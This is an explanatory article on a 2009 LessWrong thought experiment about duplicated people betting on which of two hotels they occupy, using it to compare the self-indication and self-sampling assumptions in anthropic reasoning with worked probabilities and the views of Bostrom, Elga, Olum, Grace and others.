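# "The Presumptuous Philosopher's Presumptuous Friend": a bet between copies in two hotels

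## Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher and two rules for reasoning from your own existence

*The presumptuous philosopher's presumptuous friend* is a thought experiment about probability that the user PlaidX posted on 5 October 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making. In it, copies of two people wake up in hotels of very different sizes and bet on which hotel they are in. The title plays on an earlier thought experiment, the presumptuous philosopher, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom devised around 2000 as an objection to one way of drawing conclusions from the fact that you exist. Both belong to anthropic reasoning, the part of probability and epistemology that deals with evidence you can have only because you exist to observe it.

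A self-locating credence is your degree of confidence about who, where or when you are, given what the world as a whole is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) borrows an image from the literature in which you already have the map and wonder where to put the "you are here" arrow. Copying is a convenient way to create this uncertainty, since someone who knows that a perfect duplicate of them has just woken up in an identical room has no evidence about which of the two they are. Omega, who does the copying in PlaidX's story, is a stock figure that LessWrong defines as a hypothetical super-intelligent being used in philosophical problems. The reader is usually supposed to take Omega's power and reliability for granted.

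### The scenario

Bostrom sets the story in the year 2100, when physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates, T1 and T2. Both describe a finite cosmos, but T1 implies that it contains a trillion trillion observers (10^24), and T2 a trillion trillion trillion (10^36). The physicists got this far using what Bostrom calls "super-duper symmetry", which favours neither theory over the other. They are preparing a simple experiment that will falsify one of them. The presumptuous philosopher tells them not to bother, because he can already show that T2 is "about a trillion times more likely to be true than T1". He argues only from the fact that he exists and that T2 has a trillion times as many observers he could be.

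The passage appears in several of Bostrom's works with the same numbers and slightly different wording. It goes back to Bostrom's doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000), which was approved in July 2000. Bostrom put the passage in an endnote in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001), then moved it into the main text in the book *Anthropic Bias* (2002). In every version, Bostrom argues against the self-indication assumption (SIA), the rule behind the philosopher's claim.

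### The two rules

Suppose you have a prior over possible worlds, meaning a credence in each of them before you take your own existence into account. SIA and its main rival, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), are two ways of adjusting that prior once you do take it into account. Write prior(w) for the prior credence in world w, and n(w) for the number of observers in w who could be you, as far as your evidence goes. SIA is then the rule

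credence(w) ∝ prior(w) × n(w)

where ∝ means "is proportional to": work out the product for every world, then divide each product by their sum so that the credences add up to 1. In words, SIA weights each possible world by how many observers in it could be you. If two worlds start out level and one has twice as many candidates, it ends up with twice the credence.

SSA needs one more quantity. The reference class is the set of observers from which the rule treats you as a random draw, and r(w) is the size of that class in world w. SSA is the rule

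credence(w) ∝ prior(w) × n(w) / r(w)

so what matters is the share of the reference class who could be you, and the sheer number of candidates drops out. Talk of a "random draw" can mislead here. Bostrom insists that SSA involves no physical lottery that hands out souls to bodies, and no time-travelling stork. It is a recommendation about conditional credences: how confident to be that you are such-and-such an observer, supposing the world is such-and-such.

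Both rules divide each possible world's credence equally among the candidates in that world, so each candidate gets credence(w) / n(w). If there is only one possible world, the rules agree, because this division is the only step left. In Bostrom's example, a dungeon has a hundred cells with one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. A prisoner who knows this and nothing else relevant should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga argues that the same applies to duplicates. When Dr. Evil learns that somebody has made a duplicate of him, he should think he is just as likely to be the duplicate as to be Dr. Evil.

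Equal division is plausible, but philosophers still argue about it. *Indifference and Bias in Self Locating Probability* (2026) describes one common worry: your evidence might seem to show that the universe contains a vast number of simulated minds with exactly your evidence. Under equal division, you can't believe that theory and also that you are one of the few ordinary people in it. You have to conclude that the theory is wrong or that you are the victim of a massive hallucination. SIA and SSA share this problem, if it is one, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

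Bostrom's own statement of SIA differs a little from the formula above. In *Anthropic Bias*, it says that, given that you exist, you should favour hypotheses with many observers over hypotheses with few, other things being equal. Bostrom applies this on top of SSA, which gives the same result as the formula. SIA multiplies each world's probability by r(w), the number of observers in the reference class, and SSA then multiplies it by n(w) / r(w), so the two r(w)s cancel. Joe Carlsmith, in *Learning from the fact that you exist*, prefers to state SIA directly in terms of n(w), which makes it clear that only observers who could be you count. Creatures in distant galaxies that you know you are not, for example, don't make a theory more probable. A reader who sees only the popular gloss, "SIA favours worlds with more observers", will expect observers of every sort to count.

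T2 gets its trillion-to-one advantage only if the number of observers who could be the philosopher rises in proportion to the total population. Suppose one observer in a billion has evidence matching his under either theory. Then n is 10^15 under T1 and 10^27 under T2, and the ratio is still a trillion. On the same supposition, SSA gives both theories the same factor of one in a billion, so they stay equally likely, as the physicists had judged them.

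### One person or ten

A smaller case makes the difference easier to see. Someone tosses a fair coin and creates one person in a plain room if it lands heads, or ten people in ten identical rooms if it lands tails. You wake up in such a room knowing all this. If the reference class is the people in the rooms, what is your credence in heads?

| | Heads: one person | Tails: ten people |
|---|---|---|
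| Prior | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Observers who could be you, n | 1 | 10 |
| Size of reference class, r | 1 | 10 |
| Weight under SSA, prior × n/r | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Weight under SIA, prior × n | 1/2 | 5 |
| **Credence under SSA** | **1/2** | **1/2** |
| **Credence under SIA** | **1/11** | **10/11** |

You could be in any of eleven positions, one if the coin lands heads and ten if it lands tails. Under SIA, each position gets a credence of 1/11. Under SSA, you first split your credence evenly between heads and tails, so the single heads position gets 1/2 and each of the ten tails positions gets 1/20.

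The table doesn't show that we must choose who goes into the reference class. Carlsmith illustrates this by adding nine chimpanzees to the heads world. You know you are not a chimpanzee, so n is still 1 on heads and 10 on tails, and SIA still gives heads 1/11. Under SSA, the answer depends on whether chimpanzees belong to the class. If they don't, heads stays at 1/2. If they do, only a tenth of the class could be you on heads, while all of it could be you on tails, so heads falls to 1/11. Carlsmith thinks this is a reason to abandon SSA, and it is awkward that a question about chimpanzee psychology should affect a person's credence in a coin toss. Bostrom acknowledges the difficulty. He argues that a rock is plainly outside the class, since nobody could be unsure whether they were a rock, but he finds it harder to decide about Neanderthals or people who know nothing of the experiment.

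In a variant without the chimpanzees, the rooms are numbered and the lone occupant of the heads world is in room 1. You look at your door and find that you are in room 1. Each world now has one person you could be, so SIA gives heads 1/2, the ordinary chance of the coin. Under SSA, your credence in heads rises from 1/2 to 10/11, because the whole reference class is in room 1 on heads and only a tenth of it is on tails. Seeing the number multiplies the odds of heads by ten under either rule, but SIA starts from a credence of 1/11 and SSA from 1/2.

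### The doomsday argument and the price of SIA

The doomsday argument applies the same reasoning to the human species instead of rooms. You are roughly the 60 billionth human, and by SSA that birth rank is a thousand times more probable if there will only ever be 200 billion humans than if there will be 200 trillion. In Bostrom's worked example, someone who considers only these two totals and starts with a 5% credence in the smaller one should end up with 98%.

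SIA appeals to people because it cancels this argument exactly. It raises the probability of the larger total by a factor of a thousand, the same factor by which your early birth rank lowers it. Bostrom meant the philosopher's confidence to show the drawback of cancelling the argument this way. In a cosmos where nobody knows their rank among all observers, nothing offsets the boost that SIA gives to the more populous theory.

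*Anthropic Bias* starts from a simpler case called Incubator, in which a machine tosses a fair coin and creates either one observer or several, say a million. Before learning anything about how the coin fell, an observer who follows SIA must be 99.9999% sure that the machine created a million. If the coin is replaced with a wheel that has only a one in a thousand chance of producing the million, SIA still makes the observer about 99.9% sure that it did. Bostrom already finds this wrong, because nothing the observer sees counts against the hypothesis that they are the only one. The philosopher's case is the same on a cosmic scale. If there is no relevant difference between the two cases, and we would not let the philosopher call off the experiment, then we have no right to use SIA in Incubator either. Bostrom adds that when the choice is between a finite universe and an infinite one with infinitely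 many observers, SIA gives the infinite universe a credence of 1, provided it had any nonzero prior probability. This would settle an open question in cosmology without any astronomical observation.

The argument derives no contradiction, so it works only on someone who is already sure that the philosopher is wrong, and some people are not. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum 2000) defends SIA, and *SIA > SSA, part 4* (Carlsmith 2021) defends the philosopher. Bostrom and Ćirković reply to Olum in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*. By their account, Olum accepts in his paper that the philosopher would be right if the two theories really did start out equally likely, but they regard the case as "something close to a reductio".

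They also give the story a sequel, partly to counter Olum's suggestion that a theory might deserve less prior credence the bigger the universe it describes. In 2200, the two surviving theories, T3 and T4, agree about the size of the cosmos, but under T4 observers are a trillion times more densely packed. The physicists offer the philosopher, still alive and still sure of himself, a bet: they will pay him a thousand dollars if their experiment favours T4, and he will pay them ten thousand if it favours T3. He gladly accepts, but the experiment favours T3 and he loses. Because the experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a misleading result, his odds on T4 drop only from a trillion to one to about a million to one, and he happily takes the same bet again.

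Losing the bet makes the philosopher look foolish and stubborn, but it gives no independent reason to think that his first bet was a bad one, because Bostrom and Ćirković chose the outcome. The dispute is about how often that outcome should occur. If the two theories are equally likely, the physicists' theory is right half the time, whereas by the philosopher's reasoning it is right about once in a trillion.

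Bostrom and Olum disagree about whether to count people who might have existed but do not. Bostrom holds that you should think of yourself as a sample from the observers who actually exist, because only they can think of themselves as a sample of anything. On this view, your existence counts against theories on which there would probably be no observers like you, but it does not favour a trillion observers over a million. Olum thinks possible observers should count just as actual ones do. In his example, God tosses a coin to decide whether to create ten people or a thousand, and Olum and Bostrom disagree about what you should believe on waking. Olum points out that the disagreement disappears if God creates both groups without a toss, because everyone accepts that, before you learn your room number, you are much more likely to be in the group of a thousand.

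## The hotel story and what its bet shows

PlaidX's post is a short comic dialogue. The site's archive lists it with a score of only 4 points, but it drew 82 comments.

The friend and the presumptuous philosopher are arguing about the size of the universe when Omega knocks them both out. While they are unconscious, she builds two hotels, one with a million rooms and one with a single room. She makes a million copies of both of them, puts the copies in the rooms and destroys the originals. The friend wakes up in a hotel bed next to the philosopher and finds a note from Omega explaining what she has done.

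The friend wonders which hotel they are in. The philosopher says it is obviously the big one, at odds of a million to one. The friend calls this rubbish and says they are just as likely to be in any hotel Omega builds, however many people are in it. The philosopher asks whether that includes an empty hotel. The friend allows this as a special case, but insists that otherwise the number is irrelevant. So the philosopher proposes that they go outside and check. If they are in the small hotel, he will pay the friend ten dollars, and if they are in the big one, he will just smile smugly. The friend accepts, crows that the philosopher has lost "an expected five bucks", and runs out into an atrium ten thousand storeys high, packed with smug philosophers and copies of the friend.

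The numbers in the story don't quite fit, because the two hotels have 1,000,001 rooms between them and a million pairs of copies would leave one empty. If that were the small hotel's only room, the friend's exception would apply and there would be nothing to bet on. From here on, we assume that every room holds one friend and one philosopher.

### Where the friend goes wrong

The friend's reasoning has three premises:

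1. Omega built two hotels and put people in both.
2. Nothing the friend can see or remember favours one hotel over the other.
3. If nothing in your evidence favours one occupied hotel over another, you should be equally confident of being in each.

It follows that the friend should be 50% confident of being in the small hotel. The story guarantees the first two premises, so the third must be at fault. Nothing the friend can see favours one *room* over another either, and the friend can't give the two hotels equal probability and also give all the rooms equal probability. If each hotel gets 1/2, the small hotel's only room gets 1/2, while each room in the big hotel gets 1/2,000,000. The friend is then a million times more confident of being in the small hotel's room than in any particular room of the big hotel, with no evidence for the difference.

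The third premise also makes the answer depend on what we call a hotel. Suppose Omega declares each of the big hotel's ten thousand floors to be a separate hotel. Nobody moves or learns anything about their own room, but the friend's credence in being in the one-room hotel has to fall from 1/2 to 1/10,001.

The exception for empty hotels is no better. If Omega had filled fewer of the big hotel's rooms, the friend's rule would still put the chance of being there at 1/2, whether a million rooms were filled, a thousand or just one. With none filled, the chance would suddenly drop to zero. If we count occupied rooms instead, the chance falls gradually, and it equals 1/2 only when each hotel has one occupied room.

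With every room filled, the friend could be any of 1,000,001 people, a million of whom are in the big hotel. The friend's credence in the big hotel should therefore be 1,000,000/1,000,001, or about 99.9999%, which is exactly the philosopher's million to one. He credits this to anthropic reasoning, but he doesn't need SIA for it. SIA and SSA agree here because both hotels exist, which leaves only one possible world to consider. It doesn't matter whether the philosophers in the rooms belong to the friend's reference class. Including them halves the weight SSA gives to that world, but the weight returns to 1 when we scale the credences to sum to 1.

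The friend's rule is neither SSA nor SIA. The philosopher is known for relying on SIA, but someone who rejects SIA, as Bostrom does, should still agree with the philosopher about the hotels.

### One hotel with numbered rooms

One commenter on the post thought the problem needed no anthropic reasoning, and rewrote the story to show this. In this version, Omega builds a single hotel with 1,000,001 rooms. The philosopher says that they are equally likely to be in any room. The friend gives room 870,199 a 50% chance and all the other rooms together the remaining 50%. The philosopher offers the same deal, with ten dollars if the room is 870,199. The friend checks the door and finds that the room is number 129,070.

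The commenter believed this story was exactly equivalent to the original, and it is equivalent as a probability problem. Room 870,199 corresponds to the small hotel and the other million rooms to the big one, so every copy in one story has a counterpart in the other with the same evidence and the same winnings. This story lacks only the physical gap between the two buildings, which gives the copies no evidence about which building they are in.

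The two friends' reasons do differ, however. PlaidX's friend at least has a rule, to give each hotel an equal chance. When there is only one hotel, that rule doesn't distinguish between rooms, so it can't explain why 870,199 should be special. But the original friend also gives one room a million times the credence of any other, only because it has a building to itself. A defender could say that the rewritten friend is more foolish, but this doesn't justify the original friend's confidence in that room.

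PlaidX replied that they had thought of this version too, and asked whether the original puzzle about universes was any different. Perhaps it mattered that both hotels were certain to exist, whereas only one of the physicists' theories could be true.

### The free bet and the ticket

The deal in the story is a poor test of the friend's belief, because the friend stakes nothing and wins ten dollars if they turn out to be in the small hotel. Even someone as sure as the philosopher of being in the big hotel should accept. The friend's only mistake is the boast about the five dollars. Across all the rooms, the philosophers pay out a total of $10 among 1,000,001 friends, so the average gain is about a thousandth of a cent. One commenter made much the same point to the friend in the atrium, saying that another copy had just won ten dollars and this one had lost nothing.

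The atrium doesn't refute the friend either. The story follows one of the million friends who wake up in the big hotel, but another friend has just left the small one, ten dollars richer and more convinced than ever. Bostrom and Ćirković had to pick a single outcome for the experiment in their sequel. In the hotel story both outcomes happen, one a million times and the other once, and it is that ratio that counts against the friend.

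The philosopher could make the belief cost money by charging for the bet. Suppose a ticket costs the friend $1 and pays $10 if the hotel is the small one. It is worth buying only if the friend's credence in the small hotel is above 1/10. At a credence of 1/2, the friend values the ticket at $5 and expects to make $4. The copies all have the same evidence and reason in the same way, so they all buy it. Together they pay $1,000,001 and get back $10, a loss of almost a dollar each. They would break even at a price of $10/1,000,001, again about a thousandth of a cent.

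The prisoners in Bostrom's dungeon, with its ninety blue cells and ten red ones, face the same problem on a smaller scale. One of Bostrom's reasons for 90% confidence in blue is that if all the prisoners bet accordingly, 90% will win. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, quotes his further argument that if they had any other credence, someone could bet against them so that as a group they were sure to lose money. Suppose the prisoners follow the friend's example and give each colour an equal chance. Each will then pay 50 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the cell is red. Together the hundred prisoners spend $50 and the ten in red cells collect a total of $10, so the group loses $40.

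Bostrom adds that it doesn't matter whether someone drew lots to place the prisoners in their cells or the laws of physics settled it from the start, so long as the prisoners can't use that knowledge to work out where they are. Likewise, the friend doesn't need to know how Omega decided who went where.

One reader doubted in the comments that copying people and destroying the originals is meaningfully possible, or that it would produce a "you" who is continuous with the person on the walk. The dungeon helps answer this objection because nobody in it is a copy. We can put 1,000,001 ordinary people in the rooms, each unable to tell which room is theirs, and the calculation is the same. Other commenters wondered why anyone would believe a note from a hostile stranger with a crowbar, and one said that in real life they would be certain that Omega was lying. That is sensible in practice, but it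 changes the problem, because by convention Omega tells the truth. *Counterfactual Mugging*, another thought experiment in which she appears, describes her as "absolutely honest and trustworthy".

### Must the copies have equal credence?

The case against the friend depends on giving every room the same credence. Elga states this as a general principle for perfect duplicates: "Similar centered worlds deserve equal credence." A centred world is a possible world with one person and one time marked in it, so it describes exactly what situation you are in. Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people marked in them can't tell their situations apart. In the two-hotel case there are 1,000,001 similar centred worlds for the friend, one for each room. The principle doesn't settle what to believe if a coin decides which hotel Omega builds, because the two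 outcomes are different possible worlds, and Elga calls it absurd to extend equal credence to indistinguishable situations in different worlds.

On Elga's view, the number of copies matters a great deal, and he is not entirely comfortable with this. If Dr. Evil's enemies have made one duplicate of him and threaten to torture it unless it surrenders, he can protect himself by keeping hundreds of brains in vats that share his state of mind, each facing torture if it *does* surrender. He should then be confident that he is one of those brains. His enemies could have answered with thousands of brains of their own, and he with millions. The friend's rule would stop this race, but only by ignoring where nearly all the candidates are.

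Elga also tries to prove the principle, starting from a case with two candidates. Researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep, and they also toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, which has no effect on the duplication. Elga makes three claims about what Al should think on waking:

- His credence in heads should be 10%.
- It should still be 10% if he learns that he is Al.
- It should also be 10% if he learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

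The second claim makes "tails and I am Al" nine times as probable as "heads and I am Al", and the third makes "tails and I am the duplicate" nine times as probable as "heads and I am Al" too. The two tails possibilities are therefore 45% each. That makes "heads and I am Al" 5% and leaves 5% for "heads and I am the duplicate", so Al is 50% confident that he is Al.

The third claim is the controversial one. Elga defends it with a variant in which only Al wakes up if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes up if it lands tails. He argues that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, so he should keep his credence in heads at 10%. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, reply that this argument is circular. Suppose Al starts out 90% confident that he is Al. "Heads and I am Al" then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9, and "tails and I am the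 duplicate" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1. These are equal, so when he wakes in the variant he should raise his credence in heads from 10% to 50%. His credence stays at 10% only if he already thought he was equally likely to be either man, which is what Elga set out to prove. Elga told them that he could take the third claim as a premise, but they don't find it credible on its own. They still think equal credence is reasonable when you have no reason to favour one candidate, and the friend has none.

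Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, goes further and denies that the copies need any precise credence. He distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk because she has good reason to give each slot a particular probability, while someone wondering about the price of copper in twenty years faces uncertainty because he has no basis for an exact number. Weatherson thinks that a duplicate wondering who he is also faces uncertainty, and that Elga's principle derives a precise guide to action from mere ignorance. He suggests representing the duplicate's opinion by a set of probability functions. The duplicate's credence in being the original might then be a range, such as 0.4 to 0.6 or even 0 to 1.

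This would count against the philosopher's exact million to one, but also against the friend's 50%, which is just as exact. Weatherson also wants the set to treat similar situations alike. If it contains a function that gives one room a particular credence, then for each other room it must contain a function that gives that room the same credence. So if the set contains the friend's function, which gives 1/2 to the small hotel's room, it must also contain a million others that each give 1/2 to a different room in the big hotel. The friend's credence in each room, including the small hotel's, would then range from 1/2,000,000 to 1/2. Someone with that range has no clear reason to buy the ticket or to refuse it, and can't claim that the two hotels are equally likely.

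Another alternative to Elga's principle is to favour some candidates over others. *Indifference and Bias in Self Locating Probability* examines one such view, Center Bias, which gives less credence to being someone who is massively deceived than to being someone in the same world who is not. This might help you dismiss the thought that you are a hallucinating brain. But the friend would need a bias of a million to one towards the occupant of the small hotel, and Center Bias treats all the rooms equally because every occupant has read the same truthful note and none is more deceived than another.

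Adlam's view gives the friend the most latitude. In her view, once you know everything about the world except which of several indistinguishable people you are, you can rationally divide your credence among them however you like, except perhaps that it must obey the laws of probability. No physical process assigned you to one of the bodies, so there are no chances for your credences to match. The betting arguments don't constrain you either, because they rest on the assumption that you want the greatest total winnings for everyone in your position. Adlam thinks you are free to care more about some of them than others, and that your credences in such a case just reflect how much you care about each. The friend's 50% would then suit someone who cares as much about the one copy in the small hotel as about the other million together, a possibility that one of the commenters also raised. But on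 this view 1% and 99% are just as permissible as 50%, whereas the friend claimed that the two hotels *had* to be equally likely.

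## When only one of the hotels is built

A commenter soon answered PlaidX's question about universes by pointing out that the smaller and larger groups of people both exist in the hotel story, but only one of them exists in Bostrom's problem. Another comment on *The presumptuous philosopher's presumptuous friend* made the related point that you can't be in two hotels, but you might exist in two different models of the universe. The copies in the two hotels are different people, whereas the physicists want to know which theory describes the one world they all live in.

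PlaidX responded by changing the story so that Omega tosses a coin, or looks up binary digit 5000 of pi, and builds either the small hotel or the big one. Would the philosopher still be right?

SSA and SIA disagree when only one hotel is built. Under SSA, the friend's credence in the small hotel stays at 1/2, because everyone in the reference class is in the friend's position whichever hotel Omega builds. Under SIA, the odds still favour the big hotel by a million to one, because it would contain a million people the friend could be and the small hotel only one. The friend's 50% was indefensible when both hotels existed, but here it is the correct answer under SSA. The two-hotel case therefore can't show that the philosopher is right about universes. Olum and Bostrom disagree about God's coin toss in the same way.

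The digit of pi matches the physicists' problem more closely than the coin does, because the digit, unlike the result of a coin toss, could not have been different. The friend starts with a probability of 1/2 only because the friend doesn't know the digit. If SIA is right, the friend should be almost certain of a fact of arithmetic after waking up in a hotel room.

Using the digit also avoids a complication about which hotels exist. If the coin toss is a quantum event and the many-worlds interpretation is true, Omega builds both hotels, in different branches of reality. SSA then agrees with SIA, so its answer depends on the correct interpretation of quantum mechanics. Olum finds this strange. Bostrom and Ćirković accept the consequence and suggest using it as evidence. They imagine a cosmological theory on which a world with observers has only a 10^-30 chance of existing. If there is only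 one history, our existence counts heavily against that theory, but if every branch is real, some observers were bound to exist.

### The burning tyres

The commenter who had pointed out the "or" first tried to explain it with two kinds of probability, arguing that subjectively you will very probably find yourself in a big universe, but that little follows about the objective probability that the universe is big. PlaidX didn't understand the distinction, and the commenter withdrew it, blaming 35 hours without sleep, but still expected a 50:50 chance in the one-hotel case. A similar distinction, between the physical chance of the coin and the credence of someone who wakes up, is sound. But both sides agree that the coin is fair, so this distinction doesn't settle what the friend should believe.

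The reply was a case in which Omega chooses at random whether to build the big hotel, build the small one or set fire to a pile of tyres. The commenter would presumably give each hotel a probability of 1/2 and the tyres zero. It seems suspicious that the number of people matters only when it is zero. A later comment put this as a rule that multiplies the prior by zero if there are no observers and by one if there are any, however many. Multiplying by the number of observers looks simpler.

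Olum made a similar argument against SSA nine years earlier. Suppose God creates ten billion people if a coin lands tails and some smaller number N if it lands heads. SSA gives heads a credence of 1/2 whenever N is at least one, but zero when N is zero. Under SIA, the credence falls steadily as N gets smaller.

But SSA needs no special rule for zero. If you start with a credence of 1/3 in each of Omega's options and condition on the fact that someone with your evidence exists, your credences become 1/2, 1/2 and 0, because either hotel makes this fact certain and the tyres make it impossible. Having a million guests gives a hotel no extra weight, because the multipliers are probabilities and can't exceed one.

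The sudden drop also disappears if we allow intermediate probabilities. If we replace the tyres with a second one-room hotel, which Omega fills with probability q, the same conditioning gives that hotel a credence of q/(2 + q), which falls smoothly from 1/3 to 0 as q falls from 1 to 0. The number of rooms can matter on this approach too. Suppose Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to build the big or the small hotel, then gives each room an independent one-in-a-million chance of a guest. The big hotel has a 63% chance of at least one guest, so waking up favours it by about 632,000 to one, without assuming SIA.

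A defender of SIA can reply that your evidence is stronger than "someone like me exists", because you know that *you* exist. Olum illustrates the difference with an experimenter who has a large pool of volunteers. She tosses a coin and puts ten of them in rooms on heads, or a thousand on tails. If she chooses them all at random, finding yourself in a room should make you about 99% confident of tails. But if she promised you a place in advance, you should stay at 1/2, because you would be in a room either way. Olum thinks creation resembles the random draw, because the promise singles you out and most of the thousand could not reason as you do.

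PlaidX's hotels don't quite fit either description. The friend was alive before Omega intervened, and at least one copy who remembers the walk will wake up however the coin lands. This resembles a promised place, except that every copy remembers the same walk, so none is favoured over the others and Olum's complaint about special treatment doesn't apply. The physicists have no earlier selves whose survival was guaranteed, so even the one-hotel case is an imperfect model of their problem.

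### Repeating the experiment

The commenter then proposed a definition of probability for experiments that multiply people. They imagined picking someone at random from the resulting population, putting that person through an identical experiment, picking one of the people who result from that, and so on forever. The probability of an outcome is how often it occurs along this path. According to the commenter, the ratio of big hotels to small ones is 1:1 looking forward and 1,000,000:1 looking back, which would explain why both answers are tempting. Under this definition, the tyres have no probability, because there is nobody to continue the path.

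We can check this with two rounds. A fair coin picks the hotel in each round, so there are four equally likely histories. The third column of the table shows how many people are in the final hotel if one occupant goes on to the second round. The fourth shows how many people there are at the end if every occupant goes on and a single toss decides the second round for all of them.

| First and second hotels | Chance | People at the end if one goes on | People at the end if all go on |
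|---|---|---|---|
| Small, small | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Small, big | 1/4 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Big, small | 1/4 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Big, big | 1/4 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |

The person on the path sees a big hotel in half the rounds on average, and this is still true when they look back at the end. The commenter's odds of a million to one appear only if we pool the people at the end of all four histories. If one occupant goes on to the second hotel, those odds apply only to the second hotel, because half the people in the pool had a big first hotel and half had a small one. The odds apply to both rounds only if everyone goes on.

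Only one of these histories happens, though, so most of the people in the pool never exist. SIA counts them alongside the actual people, but SSA does not. The backward look gives SIA's answer because it also counts them, and so assumes SIA.

Someone replied to the commenter and suggested picturing lines from you to your future selves. If one line leads to a future with one self and none to a future without you, there must be 14 lines to a future with 14 selves. But the lines needn't all have the same probability. If a coin flip gives the 14-self future a probability of 1/2, each of its 14 lines could have a probability of 1/28.

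SSA's answer changes if Omega actually runs the experiment many times with new people. Suppose there are two runs and nobody knows which one they are in. There is a 1/4 chance that both hotels are small, and otherwise nearly everyone is in a big one. If the reference class includes the guests from both runs, SSA now gives about 3/4 to being in a big hotel. With ten runs, this rises to about 99.9%. Olum counts it against SSA that its answer for a single run differs so much from its answer for a long series. John Leslie, who developed the doomsday argument at length, accepts the difference and says that in such cases we should not base our probabilities on endless repetition. He has a point, since with many repetitions hotels of both sizes almost certainly exist, as they do in the version where Omega builds both.

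### Armstrong's chain of cases

The commenter also mentioned expecting 50:50 in a set of lettered cases "from B onwards", where someone else had claimed 99%. This almost certainly refers to an argument for SIA that Stuart Armstrong, who later developed anthropic decision theory, had posted on LessWrong in September 2009. It starts with a case that nobody disputes and changes it a little at a time:

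- **A.** A hundred people wake up in a hundred rooms. One door is red on the outside and the other 99 are blue. You should be 99% confident that yours is blue.
- **B.** An hour later, you learn that a coin toss will decide who dies. Heads kills the person behind the red door, and tails kills everyone behind a blue one. You survive.
- **C.** The coin lands before the experimenter creates anyone, but the killing still happens later.
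- **D.** You learn the rules only after the killing.
- **E.** The victims die before they wake up.
- **F.** The experimenter never creates the victims.

Armstrong sees no reason to change the 99% probability at any step. In case F, this means a world with 99 people is 99 times as probable as a world with one, as SIA implies.

The commenter rejects the chain of cases too early. In case B, you are 99% confident before the toss that your door is blue. Your chance of survival is 1/2 whatever the door's colour, so surviving tells you nothing about the colour. The commenter objected that the toss changes the number of participants, but all hundred existed before the toss and could form a credence then, which survivors can update by ordinary conditioning.

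A defender of SSA can accept the 99% answer in the first three cases and reject it in a later one. Suppose the reference class contains everyone who ever wakes up. In case D, 99 of the hundred people end up in your position on heads and one does on tails, so SSA still gives 99%. In case E, the victims never wake up, so they aren't in the class. Everyone in the class is then in your position whether the coin lands heads or tails, and your credence in a blue door falls to 50%. If the class contains only people who know the rules, your credence already falls to 50% in case D.

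Armstrong later added two cases between C and D, in which the victims hear the rules before they die. In the second, they learn that they are going to die before they hear the rules. These cases make the step to D look smaller, but someone with the narrow class can still refuse it. The argument can't force a supporter of SSA to accept SIA, but it does show a consequence of refusing. With the broader class, your confidence about the colour of your own door depends on whether some other people woke briefly before they died.

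### Is the philosopher's confidence absurd?

Olum defends the philosopher but leaves room for a less extreme conclusion about cosmology. He compares a theory that posits a vast universe to the promise of a stranger who asks you for a dollar and says he will return ten tomorrow. You refuse, and would still refuse if he promised ten million, so your trust must fall at least as fast as the promise grows. Perhaps a theory should likewise lose prior credence in proportion to the size of its universe, which would cancel the boost from SIA.

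Bostrom and Ćirković reply that Occam's razor is a reason to avoid unnecessary assumptions, not large amounts of matter or space. Cosmologists readily consider enormous and even infinite universes. They also complain that Olum adopts SIA to avoid the doomsday argument, then a new prior to avoid the consequences of SIA. He can't adjust the prior in the one-hotel case, because a fair coin fixes it at 1/2. His verdict on God's coin toss therefore commits him to accepting the million-to-one odds here.

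SSA can also lead to extreme confidence. Katja Grace, in *The unpresumptuous philosopher*, imagines a colleague who follows SSA and is unmoved on hearing that T2 has a trillion times as many observers. When physicists discover where our planet lies in the cosmos under both theories, this colleague becomes virtually certain of T1, while the presumptuous philosopher becomes undecided again. Haggstrom (2022), in *Another presumptuous philosopher*, describes the step that produces this confidence: the SSA reasoner begins with a physical prior, then updates on finding themselves in a particular body at a particular place and time. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a version in which someone starts undecided about whether a digit is odd or even, then becomes almost certain that it is even after taking their early birth rank into account.

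The hotels work the same way as the ten numbered rooms. If Omega numbers the rooms from 1 and the friend sees room number 1 on the door, the odds on the big hotel fall by a factor of a million under either rule. They end up even under SIA, and at a million to one for the small hotel under SSA. The best compromise starts at a thousand to one for the big hotel and ends at a thousand to one for the small one.

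Bostrom and Ćirković avoid this choice by letting the reference class change with what you know. Before looking at the door, the friend could compare themselves with guests who don't know their room, and afterwards only with guests who know they are in room 1. That allows a credence of 1/2 both times, but the friend must then ignore evidence that is a million times more probable in one hotel than in the other. Grace finds this worse than either extreme, because we have far better reasons to trust ordinary conditioning than to trust our discomfort with big changes of mind. She concludes that we should move towards SIA, because people usually treat the philosopher's confidence as a problem only for SIA. Her comparison weakens that objection, but it gives no independent reason to think SIA is true.

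*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues more ambitiously that every rival to SIA must accept the doomsday argument, along with even stranger conclusions. Olum uses an example from Bostrom's book to show how strange SSA can get. A nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, and humanity resolves to colonise space if it does. If the colonies would multiply the total number of people by a thousand, SSA lowers the chance of an explosion from 90% to under 1%. This is true even if the star has already either exploded or failed to, but the light hasn't reached us yet. Bostrom denies that this is as bad as it seems, but Olum thinks it is easier to reject the reasoning.

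SIA can also have odd results when a prediction succeeds. In an example of Leslie's, a theory allows planets only at a certain distance from the centre of the galaxy, and astronomers then find the Sun there. Under SIA, this apparently strong support only makes the theory as probable as a rival that puts planets everywhere, because the rival's larger population made it more probable to begin with. Olum admits that this is counterintuitive, but accepts it.

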